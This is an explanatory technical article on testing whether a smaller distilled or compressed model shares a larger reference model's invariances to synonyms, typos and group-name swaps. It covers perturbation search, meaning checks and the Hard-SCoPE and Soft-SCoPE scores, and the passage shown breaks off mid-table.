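# Testing whether a smaller model inherits a larger model's invariances

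## What it means for a smaller model to inherit an invariance

A machine-learning model is invariant to a change in its input when the change leaves its output the same. For example, a film-review classifier that gives "a warm, funny film" and "a warm, funny movie" the same label is invariant to swapping "film" for "movie". Large models learn many invariances in training, some useful and some harmful, and people who replace a large model with a smaller one usually want the smaller model to keep the useful ones.

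The usual way to check a smaller replacement model is to compare its score with the larger model's on a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with known answers. Even if the scores are within a point or two, users will phrase things in ways the benchmark did not, so someone still has to judge whether the smaller model will treat a reworded request as the larger one did. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes how training small models on the output of large ones has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. The report draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. Developers train models this way to keep selected skills in systems that cost less to run, but the smaller models may or may not also inherit stability under rewording.

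### Reference, target and distillation

An inheritance test checks a target model, usually the smaller one, for the invariances of a reference model, usually the larger one. The target may be a smaller model trained separately, or a compressed copy of the reference with some weights removed or stored at lower precision. It may also come from distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large model's outputs or internal features. In that case, the reference is usually called the teacher and the target the student.

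Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard form. The student minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

$$L = \alpha\,H(y,\,p_S) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,H(p_T^{\tau},\,p_S^{\tau})$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the possible answers, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probabilities move away from their target. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both sets of probabilities so that the student can learn from the small differences in the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers. The weight $\alpha$ on the correct label works best fairly low.

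Both penalties are computed on one input at a time, so neither compares the student's answers before and after a change to the input. A student that picks up its teacher's invariance therefore does so as a by-product. Hinton and colleagues saw signs of this in their first experiment, on handwritten digits. They trained a large network on images shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, which never saw a shifted image, made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the student had absorbed what the teacher learned from the shifts. That is plausible, but an error count does not measure invariance, and the teacher had also benefited from other techniques against overfitting that the small network lacked.

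The more recent *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states more confidently that, with an appropriate set-up, the student inherits the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy. One has to measure whether a particular student has done so.

### Accuracy gap and agreement

A perturbation is a change to an input, such as a typo or a synonym. The original input is the base input, and it forms a pair with its perturbed version. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it should leave the correct answer unchanged.

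Two common measures compare models without pairing base inputs with their perturbed versions. The accuracy gap is the absolute difference in accuracy, $|acc(m_1) - acc(m_2)|$. Agreement is the share of inputs, either base or perturbed, on which both models give the same prediction, right or wrong. The accuracy gap only loosely constrains agreement. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ must disagree on at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ of the inputs and may disagree on as many as $e_1 + e_2$, up to the whole set. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from none to a fifth of the inputs.

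A compressed model can match its original's accuracy while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) described compressed language models whose accuracy barely changed even though many individual answers flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) looked for the same effect in public evaluation records, using 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on some task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and exactly as many changed from wrong to right, though that test had only 198 questions and used an older compressed model.

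Agreement does not measure how changed answers affect accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an example with Gemma-3-4B on school mathematics problems. Two methods of removing weights changed nearly the same share of answers, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Opposite verdicts, same invariance

A model is invariant to a change in its input if its answer stays the same, so two models can share an invariance even if they never give the same answer. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2023) illustrates this with content moderation, replacing "killer" with "slayer" in the sentence "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind". A moderation model for general social media labels both versions inoffensive, while a second model, fine-tuned to protect children,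 labels both offensive. The models disagree on both versions, but they share an invariance because the swap changes neither model's label.

The converse is more worrying for anyone replacing a model. Both models could label the "killer" sentence inoffensive, while only the second changes its label when the word is "slayer". If this happens across a whole test set, the models agree on every base input, so a benchmark of base inputs won't reveal the difference. The table lists every combination for a reference model that labels both versions inoffensive.

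| Target on "killer" | Target on "slayer" | Agree on base input | Agree on reworded input | Target ignores the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offensive | offensive | no | no | yes |
| inoffensive | offensive | yes | no | no |
| offensive | inoffensive | no | yes | no |
| inoffensive | inoffensive | yes | yes | yes |

When there are only two labels and the reference gives the same label before and after the change, the target's label also stays the same exactly when the two agreement columns match. This rule can fail with three or more labels. For example, a target can switch from "offensive" to "needs review" and disagree with the reference both times, so the columns match even though its answer changed.

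Overall agreement rates also can't establish invariance, even with two labels. Suppose the reference model gives the same answer to each base input and its reworded version, and the target disagrees with it on 10% of the base inputs and 10% of the reworded ones. The target changed none of its answers if the disagreements fall on the same pairs, but changed its answer on 20% of pairs if they fall on different ones. The pairs therefore have to be scored individually, as they are in Rawal and Toneva's two measures, Hard-SCoPE and Soft-SCoPE.

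### Whose judgement sets the standard

In the older tradition, people decide which changes to an input should not matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool, modeled on software testing, that tests language models using only their inputs and outputs. In an invariance test, one of its three test types, the tester perturbs an input in a way that should preserve the label, and the model fails if its prediction changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test compares the model's predictions only with each other.

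CheckList found failures in models that looked accurate. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, scored 92.7% on a standard sentiment test after fine-tuning, but swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed its prediction in 7.6% of cases. The figure for Google's commercial sentiment service was 20.8% as of late 2019. Those models are long out of date, but newer work still uses the method as a starting point. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which covers software testing for models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, describes it at length as one of the few related tools.

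CheckList is an indirect way to compare two models, though, because it measures each against a human expectation. Two models that both fail 7% of the tests may fail on different sentences. Rawal and Toneva instead use the reference model's behaviour as the standard. They find perturbations that don't change it and test whether the same perturbations change the target model's behaviour. The test depends on the choice of reference, because a different model would be invariant to different perturbations.

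Which standard to use depends on the decision. To find out whether a model is good enough, a team should ask people which changes to the input ought not to matter. If the team has built a product around one model and wants to know whether a replacement will behave differently, it has reason to use the old model's behaviour as the standard. In practice, this second approach still relies on human judgement, because Rawal and Toneva's main perturbations are synonyms and typos, which people would mostly call harmless. That judgement can be open to question. The example treats "killer" and "slayer" as equivalent, but "killer" is slang praise for a game and "slayer" hardly is, so a reader could reasonably see a difference.

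A reference model's invariances may also be mistakes. Rawal and Toneva mention a captioning model that ignores word order and so treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same caption. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, when it judged whether two questions were duplicates. It failed every test built on pairs such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", where the order of the names changes the question. A student that copied this behaviour exactly would score perfectly on shared invariance but get every such pair wrong.

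### Stable, sharing, or inheriting

Discussions of distillation often merge three questions that need different evidence: whether the smaller model is stable, whether it shares the larger model's stability, and whether it got that stability from the larger model.

Stability can be measured on the smaller model alone, by counting how often its output stays the same when the input is perturbed. A broken model that labels every sentence inoffensive would get a perfect score. Measuring shared invariance also requires the larger model, because the test includes only perturbations that leave the larger model's output unchanged. A high score may still mean little, since a smaller model that is stable under nearly every perturbation will share nearly every invariance of any larger model. Inheritance means that the smaller model has an invariance because it learned from the larger one, so testing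 for it requires a control, such as a model of the same design that never learned from the larger model.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on image classifiers in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* They trained a teacher on pictures with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, then trained students on pictures without those alterations. At test time they changed the colours of 50,000 images and counted how often each model kept its prediction. The teacher kept it on 92.5% of the images, a student trained to imitate the teacher's output probabilities on 82.1%, and a student trained without a teacher on 71.3%. Most of the distilled student's stability would therefore have been there without the teacher, which added 10.8 points, about half the gap between the independent student and the teacher.

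These results are good evidence that something passed from teacher to student, but weaker evidence that the two share the same invariances. Each percentage describes one model on its own, so the student may have been invariant on images where the teacher was not. Ojha and colleagues averaged over two training runs, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports substantial variation among students distilled separately, so a result from one student may not hold for another.

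Someone deciding whether to deploy one finished model can reasonably check only whether it shares the larger model's invariance. Where the invariance came from matters more to a developer who plans to distil again, perhaps from a different teacher, and needs to know what the teacher contributes.

### The retention assumption

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that research on distillation habitually skips these questions. The paper takes a position and reports no new experiment. Its target is what Wang calls the retention assumption:

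$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c(S) \approx c(T)$$

A student $S$ can match its teacher $T$ on the headline metric $m$ and still lose another capability $c$ that matters in use. Distillation makes the student match the teacher on the outputs the developer chose to observe, over the inputs the developer chose to train on, but the student's other behavior can differ from the teacher's. Wang therefore describes distillation as a lossy projection, and defines the loss of a capability as the average discrepancy between teacher and student on inputs where that capability matters. For invariance to synonyms, those inputs would be pairs of sentences, and the discrepancy would be how often one model keeps its label while the other changes it.

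Wang's logic is plainly right, but it is harder to say how widely researchers make the mistake. Wang sorts existing findings into nine kinds of loss, listing invariances under losses of internal representation, and adds a checklist of 50 papers, which Wang says is not a systematic meta-analysis. This evidence shows that such losses occur and that methods exist for measuring many of them. It does not establish how often a serious loss goes unreported when a paper gives only a headline score.

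Later work gives the argument some support. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note that a student can match its teacher's accuracy or perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and still differ from it in truthfulness and ethical judgement. In students distilled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, their repair method improved the measure of ethical judgement by 5.3% to 8.6%, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.56% in the same experiments. This suggests that perplexity is a poor proxy for ethical judgement.

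Wang proposes that each paper include a short Distillation Loss Statement. Authors would name the intended use, the headline metric and the other teacher capabilities that matter for that use. They would then report how they tried to preserve those capabilities, which difficult inputs they tested them on, what the student lost or what they did not measure, and why the remaining losses are acceptable. For the children's moderation model, they might report how often synonyms and misspellings change the student's verdict but not the teacher's. Wang sets no numerical thresholds because a loss that is tolerable in a toy classifier may be intolerable in a medical assistant.

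Wang accepts that distillation will lose something, since developers do it to get a smaller and cheaper model, and that a narrow, low-risk task may need only a brief statement. Wang also acknowledges that measurement costs money and that many capabilities are hard to define. Some divergence is welcome. For example, a student that responds to word order where its teacher did not has lost an invariance and improved. Wang therefore asks authors to separate harmful losses from acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and unmeasured differences. In the hardest case, where outsiders can reach the teacher only through its answers, Wang asks authors to test what they can observe and state what they cannot.

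## Generating input changes that the larger model ignores

A test for shared invariance starts with pairs of inputs on which the reference model gives the same output. Two sentences from an ordinary test set usually differ in too many ways to make a useful pair, so Rawal and Toneva make their own pairs by changing one sentence at a time and checking the reference model's output after each change.

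### The four parts

Rawal and Toneva's procedure comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input until a model gets it wrong. They adapted TextAttack, a Python library in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divided such attacks into four parts. The transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and the constraints rule out some of them. The goal function scores each changed sentence. The search method selects which changed sentences to score, because there are usually far too many to score them all.

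An attacker's goal function gives high scores to sentences that push the model towards a wrong answer. Rawal and Toneva reversed this and look for the sentence that moves the model's output least:

$$C(x;m)=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x'\in S(x),\;x'\neq x}\;\lVert m(x)-m(x')\rVert_1$$

Here $m(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the reference model $m$ assigns to the possible labels for the input $x$, and $S(x)$ is the set of changed sentences that the transformation and constraints allow. The double bars denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists and runs from 0 (identical) to 2. Rawal and Toneva don't state the condition $x'\neq x$, but without it the original sentence would always give the smallest distance, zero. They also tried the KL divergence, another common measure, and it had little effect on their conclusions.

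For images, a program can adjust pixels a little at a time by following the model's gradients. For text, it has to try replacing whole words, because there is no halfway point between "film" and "movie".

### Synonyms, typos and group names

Rawal and Toneva's main transformation replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For example, it changes "movie" to "film" in "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie". Their typo transformation rearranges the letters between a word's first and last, so "fast" becomes "fsat". In both cases, constraints prevent the search from changing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), words of fewer than four letters, and any word it has already changed. These constraints prevent changes to "not", but they can leave only one or two words in a short sentence that the search can change.

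Another transformation, which Rawal and Toneva call Fairness, swaps the names of protected groups, for example changing "Men love sports" to "Women love sports". It has no added constraints, but it only works on sentences that mention such a group. Rawal and Toneva took their sentences from a collection covering 71 protected categories in six domains, such as gender. They then repeated the synonym and typo tests on the same sentences, so that a change of sentences would not cause differences between the three results.

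The two sentences about sports make different claims, but the swap counts as meaning-preserving for a sentiment classifier, which should rate both as equally positive. Whether a perturbation is valid therefore depends on the task. In tests on program code, where renaming a variable is much like substituting a synonym, the changed program must still do the same thing.

### A search in two rounds

Suppose the reference model gives "The film is funny" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and only "film" and "funny" can be changed. The synonym lists offer "movie" and "picture" for "film", and "comic" and "odd" for "funny". Greedy search scores each single-word change, keeps the best one, and repeats from there. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

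| Round | Changed sentence | Probability of "positive" | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The movie is funny | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 1 | The picture is funny | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 1 | The film is comic | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1 | The film is odd | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| 2 | The movie is comic | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 2 | The movie is odd | 0.42 | 0.96 |

With two labels, the L1 distance is twice the change in either probability. The search keeps "movie" in the first round, so it can change only "funny" in the second. It replaces that with "comic" and ends with "The movie is comic" because no words are left to change. TextAttack's code also keeps the highest-scoring sentence in each round, and it stops when the goal is met or the candidates run out. In an attack, the goal is usually to flip the label, so a search for invariance needs a different stopping rule, such as a tolerance. A tester who accepted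 any distance up to 0.06 would have stopped after one round in this example.

The example also shows a weakness of searching for changes to several words at once. "Movie" alone raised the probability by three points and "comic" alone lowered it by five, and together they nearly cancelled out. The reference is stable under the combined change but sensitive to each word. A target that responds to only one of the words would seem to lack an invariance that the reference doesn't quite have either. Testers who care about individual substitutions can avoid this by allowing only one change per sentence.

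Greedy search can also miss the best answer. It never scored "The picture is comic", which might have had a distance of zero.

The formula picks the smallest available change, which may still be large, so the tester has to check afterwards that the reference model kept its label. Rawal and Toneva did this with BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. BERT kept its label on every synonym pair, and most of these pairs had a distance close to zero. The distances for typos were larger, and the label changed in a few pairs, which are excluded from scoring. A tester should report how many pairs were excluded, because the exclusions mean that different perturbations and different reference models are scored on slightly different sets of sentences.

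### Queries and direction

Every row of the table requires an output from the reference model, so the search requires access to that model. The resulting pairs are specific to the reference model, so swapping the reference and target changes what is tested. With BERT as the reference and DistilBERT, its distilled version, as the target, the test checks whether the smaller model responds to input changes that the larger one ignores. Reversing the roles can reveal changes that only DistilBERT ignores.

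The number of queries grows quickly with the length of the text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) notes that a text with $W$ words and $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W-1$ changed versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion for 20 words with five substitutes each. Greedy search scores at most $TW$ versions in the first round, $T(W-1)$ in the second and so on. The total is on the order of $W^2T$ queries, or at most 1,050 for the same text.

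Yoo and colleagues also found that greedy attacks on BERT with WordNet synonyms took an average of 69 queries on short film reviews and 1,480 on longer Yelp reviews. These figures are only a rough guide for an invariance search, which stops under different conditions. Attacks can use fewer queries by first ranking the words by their importance to the prediction and then changing them in that order. One version of this method needed 232 queries on the Yelp reviews, but it fooled the model on 55.3% of them, compared with 63.2% for the full greedy search. An invariance search could probably use the same shortcut, starting with the least important words.

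The search takes little time when the reference model is small. Rawal and Toneva needed 1.2 seconds per sentence for synonyms and 0.48 seconds for typos on one data-centre graphics processor, so their 872 film-review sentences would take about 17 minutes for synonyms and seven for typos. The number of queries becomes a problem when the reference is a commercial model behind an API, and Rawal and Toneva list it among the limitations of their method. If the tester can see only the model's answers, they have to estimate each probability by asking the same question several times, which multiplies the number of queries.

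In their experiment with commercial models, Rawal and Toneva searched on GPT-2, which they could run themselves, and used OpenAI's models only as targets. A target has to process only two sentences per pair, and the experiment cost about $55 for 100 base sentences. But a company replacing a large commercial model with a small one of its own would need to search on the large model, which is more expensive.

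### Searched, fixed or adversarial changes

Searching for input changes that the reference model ignores suits a team that is replacing that particular model and can query it many times. Other ways of choosing the changes suit other questions.

Many testers choose the changes before running any model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, spacing errors, padding characters and paraphrases to existing benchmarks and tested every model on the same kinds of change. A single kind of perturbation altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. A fixed list like this measures how often changes that weren't tailored to a model disrupt it. It suits teams that are comparing many models or that know how their users type.

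A fixed list can also provide pairs for a shared-invariance test. The tester runs the reference on both versions of each input and keeps the pairs that get the same label. This takes two reference queries per pair. It also measures how often the reference is invariant, which a search cannot do because it looks only for changes that leave the reference's label the same. For a large model behind an API, a fixed list will often be the only affordable option.

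Fixed lists can also be ambiguous, because two studies that report results for "typos" may mean different things by the word. *perturber* (2026) tries to solve this with a shared catalogue of 68 exactly defined perturbations. Paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy to process. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's paraphrases did little harm to scores and occasionally improved them, and they suggest that the rewriting may have standardised the language. The paraphrasing model may also refuse some inputs, though usually not many. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which used five paraphrases of each question, it refused 31 of 53,966 questions.

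An adversarial search looks for input changes that alter the target model's output. It tests whether someone who tries can find a harmless-looking change that makes the model fail. That matters for a moderation filter, since people will keep rewording a banned message until it gets through. To test inheritance this way, the tester would keep only the changes that alter the target's output but not the reference model's.

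Engineers can examine the resulting list of failures, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter one, because the number found depends on how hard the tester searches. In one comparison in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which used paraphrases written to expose factual errors, one paraphrase per question produced 84 failures. When the testers allowed five paraphrases per question and counted a question as a failure if any of them caused one, the number rose to 182.

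### When synonyms and typos change the meaning

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the method Rawal and Toneva adopted from PWWS, a 2019 attack, pools the synonyms of all the senses. An adversarial search on "The film is funny" would therefore soon arrive at "The film is odd", even though "odd" is a synonym of "funny" only when "funny" means strange. A target that labelled the new sentence negative would hardly be wrong.

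Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often PWWS replaced a word with a synonym for the wrong sense in 4,140 altered news texts. Of 26,600 replacements, 75.4% were synonyms for the wrong sense and only 20.2% were synonyms for the right one. In one of their examples, the film review "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be a suitable replacement for "recommend", but the pooled synonym list also contains "urge".

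The figure needs some care because software assigned the senses, so some will be wrong, and because the texts came from successful attacks, which favour swaps that change the classifier's output. Rawal and Toneva's search favours swaps that preserve the output, so it would tend to reject "odd", which changes BERT's output. It would still accept a wrong-sense synonym that left the output unchanged. Their published examples include "allows us to hope" becoming "allows us to trust", and "too slow" becoming "too tiresome". A reader would probably give each review the same verdict as before, but the meaning of the sentences has changed slightly.

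More careful dictionary rules have not solved the problem. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) takes synonyms only from a word's first listed sense, filters out rare words and poor matches in length, and restores the original tense. Yet its example of a verb replacement, "Who prevailed the game?", is ungrammatical.

Language models choose synonyms in context, but they also make mistakes. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, told a Llama model to replace words with synonyms while preserving technical terms, yet in their printed example the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.72 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Some of that loss may come from damaged terminology, and that part is weak evidence of how the models handle harmless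 rewording. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), where a language model graded students' answers, synonyms hurt the grading more than any other change, and in the errors examined, the substitution had altered the meaning or broken the grammar.

Rearranging a word's middle letters to make a typo can produce another real word, as when "a martial drama" becomes "a marital drama". A dictionary lookup catches these cases. It should also catch words such as "good", where swapping the two middle letters changes nothing.

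### Checking the pairs

The most direct check is to ask people to label the changed texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge the sentiment of reviews, some of them altered by nine attacks. They correctly labeled 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. For reviews altered by PWWS, the figure was 74.8%. Without the originals as a baseline, a tester would attribute the entire error rate of roughly 25% to PWWS, even though people mislabel about 11% of unaltered reviews.

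A label check is more lenient than a check on meaning. It would pass "tiresome" for "slow", and many of the wrong-sense synonyms that Chiang and Lee counted may leave a text's label clear. This leniency is acceptable if the models produce only labels. A label check is also the only suitable check for protected-group swaps, which deliberately change the meaning. If the models answer questions, the tester needs to check whether the question still has the same answer.

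Romanou and colleagues used that standard, passing a perturbation if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. They had a language model judge 2,400 pairs from the four kinds of change most likely to cause problems: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. Five pairs failed, about 0.2%. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model's judgement 94% of the time. The failures affected words that the question's logic depended on, for example by splitting "greater than". For the paraphrases, about 98% of human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Romanou and colleagues had mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to make sure the raters were using the whole scale.

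These rates are far better than those for PWWS, largely because nobody had selected the changes for fooling a model, and because a misspelled word usually remains recognisable, whereas a wrong-sense synonym suggests a different meaning. Small audits can also understate the failure rate. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a language model rated rewritten descriptions of software tools' parameters and found no serious change of meaning in 46 pairs, but with so few pairs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

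Language-model judges can also be too lenient. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that they often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. To fix this, it made the prompt stricter, counted only the top score as a pass, and added filters, which it tested against human judgements.

Another option is an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. A pair passes if each sentence follows from the other, so "The film is odd" should fail. The tester should try the entailment model on typos first, since misspellings may affect it as much as the models under test. If it is closely related to the reference model, it may also miss the same changes in meaning.

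Older automatic filters can miss changes in meaning and grammatical errors. Many attacks accept a changed sentence if its embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, stays close to the original's. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with their opposites moved the embedding about as little as replacing them with synonyms. They also put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 grammatical texts, and a popular grammar checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

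Showing that one kind of perturbation preserves meaning doesn't show that another does, so the tester should check a sample of each. *perturber* measures how well each of its perturbations preserves meaning, and these measurements revealed two defects in its code. Rawal and Toneva's scoring counts a pair even if its meaning has changed, as with "a martial drama" and "a marital drama", provided BERT gives both the same label. The tester should drop such pairs beforehand or score them separately, because the target model may be right to change its label on them.

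## Scoring whether the smaller model ignores them too

Once the pairs are ready, the tester runs the target model on both versions of each input. Rawal and Toneva score the results in two ways. Hard-SCoPE is the share of pairs on which the target keeps its label. Soft-SCoPE also takes into account how the probabilities behind the labels move. (SCoPE stands for "shared capabilities through perturbed examples".)

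### Counting kept labels

Call the reference model $m_1$ and the target $m_2$, and let $y_m(x)$ be the label to which model $m$ gives the highest probability on input $x$. Let $K$ be the set of pairs $(x,x')$ on which the reference keeps its label, so that $y_{m_1}(x)=y_{m_1}(x')$, and let $|K|$ be the number of such pairs. Then

$$\text{Hard-SCoPE}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(x,x')\in K}\mathbb{1}\big[\,y_{m_2}(x)=y_{m_2}(x')\,\big]$$

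The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the pairs on which the target also keeps its label. The vertical bar on the left means "given".

Suppose a tester has 872 pairs. The reference keeps its label on 860 of them, and the target keeps its own label on 817 of those 860. Hard-SCoPE is 817/860, or 95%. The other 12 pairs don't affect the score. Counting them as failures would lower the target's score because the reference changed its label.

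The correct answers appear nowhere in the formula, so Hard-SCoPE has to be reported with accuracy.

If the search succeeds on every input, $K$ contains all the pairs, and Hard-SCoPE is the share of them on which the target keeps its label. The reference then affects the score only by determining which pairs are used.

Rawal and Toneva found that both scores were stable with as few as 50 base inputs. But their confidence intervals are for an average over 100 trials, and a tester usually runs only one. With 50 pairs and a true score of 95%, a single result can fall between about 88% and 100%. With 872 pairs, the range narrows to roughly 93.5% to 96.5%.

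### What the two agreement rates imply

Rawal and Toneva repeated their experiments on AG News, a collection of news articles that models sort into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table shows possible outcomes for one pair when the reference model labels both inputs "business". A 1 means the models agree, or the target keeps its label.

| Target on base input | Target on perturbed input | Agreement on base input | Agreement on perturbed input | Hard-SCoPE |
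|---|---|---|---|---|
| business | business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| business | world | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| world | business | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| world | world | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| world | sports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows follow the same pattern as the moderation example. With two labels, Hard-SCoPE is 1 exactly when the two agreements match, which Rawal and Toneva call "agreement between agreement-rates". That rule does not hold in the fifth row, which needs a third label.

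The rule fails only when the models disagree on both versions. If they agree on both, the target must have kept its label, and if they agree on only one, it must have changed it. If they disagree on both, a target with two possible labels must have given the same one each time, but with four labels it could have switched among the three that the reference didn't choose.

Published agreement rates can still put limits on Hard-SCoPE. Suppose the reference keeps every label, and the target agrees with it on 95% of base inputs and 85% of perturbed ones. The two models then agree on exactly one version in at least 10% of pairs, so Hard-SCoPE is at most 90%. They agree on both versions in at least 80% of pairs, so Hard-SCoPE is at least 80%. These limits hold for any number of labels, but a ten-point range is too wide for many decisions.

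### Weighting pairs by how the probabilities move

A target can keep its label while becoming much less sure of it. Soft-SCoPE measures this by comparing the changes in the two models' probabilities. For each model, the change is $\Delta m = m(x')-m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is again the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. The score is

$$\text{Soft-SCoPE}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(x,x')\in K} w(x,x')\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,y_{m_2}(x)=y_{m_2}(x')\,\big]$$

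$$w(x,x')=\text{decay}\big(\lVert \Delta m_1-\Delta m_2\rVert_1\big)$$

The double bars denote the L1 distance, as in the search. The decay function turns this distance $d$ into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, with smaller distances giving larger weights. Rawal and Toneva use a linear decay but do not state its slope. The examples below assume $w=1-d/2$. With two labels, $d$ can't exceed 2 on a pair where both models keep their labels, so this choice uses the whole range of weights.

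The table gives the results for four possible targets when the reference's probabilities move from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12). It lists only the first probability because the second is always one minus the first.

| Model | Before | After | Change | Distance from the reference's change | Weight | Hard-SCoPE | Soft-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 | | | | |
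| Target A | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Target B | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Target C | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Target D | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

For target A, the two changes are (−0.02, +0.02) and (−0.35, +0.35). They differ by 0.33 in each position, so the distance is 0.66. Target B's change is (−0.03, +0.03). It differs from (−0.02, +0.02) by 0.01 in each position, so the distance is 0.02.

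On the base input alone, target A (0.95) is closer to the reference (0.90) than target B (0.70) is. Soft-SCoPE compares only the changes from these starting levels, so target B scores higher.

Soft-SCoPE cannot exceed Hard-SCoPE, because it multiplies each pair's 1 or 0 by a weight of at most 1. Dividing Soft-SCoPE by Hard-SCoPE gives the average weight on the pairs where the target keeps its label. This average helps when comparing two targets, since the one with the lower Soft-SCoPE may only have changed more labels. If Hard-SCoPE is 80% and Soft-SCoPE is 76%, the average weight is 0.95, and changed labels account for 20 of the 24 percentage points between Soft-SCoPE and 100%.

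Soft-SCoPE varies smoothly only while the target keeps its label, though Rawal and Toneva describe it simply as varying smoothly. Target D's probabilities change exactly as the reference's do, but it scores zero because the small change crosses 0.50 and so changes its label.

### High Hard-SCoPE with low Soft-SCoPE

With this combination, the target usually keeps its labels, but its probabilities move differently from the reference's. Rawal and Toneva saw such a difference between two OpenAI models with similar Hard-SCoPE. It can be an early sign of label changes. Target A's probability, for example, is now close enough to 0.50 that a second synonym might change its label.

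*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) uses a related warning sign for models that answer questions about images. It treats a shrinking margin as instability even when the answer stays the same, where the margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of its closest competitor. Target A is less stable by this measure, since its margin falls from 2.94 to 0.41, while target B's falls only from 0.85 to 0.71.

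A low Soft-SCoPE can also be harmless. Target C scores even lower than target A, although it became more confident in its label. Similarly, if the reference fell from 0.95 to 0.60 and a target's probabilities didn't change, the weight would be only 0.65, even though the target was steadier than the reference. A tester who gets a low Soft-SCoPE should therefore check the direction of the changes before deciding that the target is fragile.

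The way the pairs were made also affects what Soft-SCoPE measures. A search chooses perturbations that barely move the reference's probabilities, so the distance between the reference's change and the target's is almost the same as the size of the target's change. In the table, the reference's change has a size of 0.04 and target A's has a size of 0.70, so the distance must lie between 0.66 and 0.74.

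BERT's probabilities barely moved on most of the searched synonym pairs, so Soft-SCoPE mainly measures how little the target's probabilities move there. Testing whether two models become less confident on the same inputs requires pairs on which the reference keeps its label but its probabilities shift noticeably. Typos, or a list of changes fixed in advance, are more likely to provide such pairs.

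### Why direction matters

The score of a small model given a large one usually differs from the score of the large model given the small one. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and it applies even when both scores use the same list of perturbations. Suppose a large and a small model are tested on the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Small model keeps its label | Small model changes its label |
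|---|---|---|
| **Large model keeps its label** | 68 | 22 |
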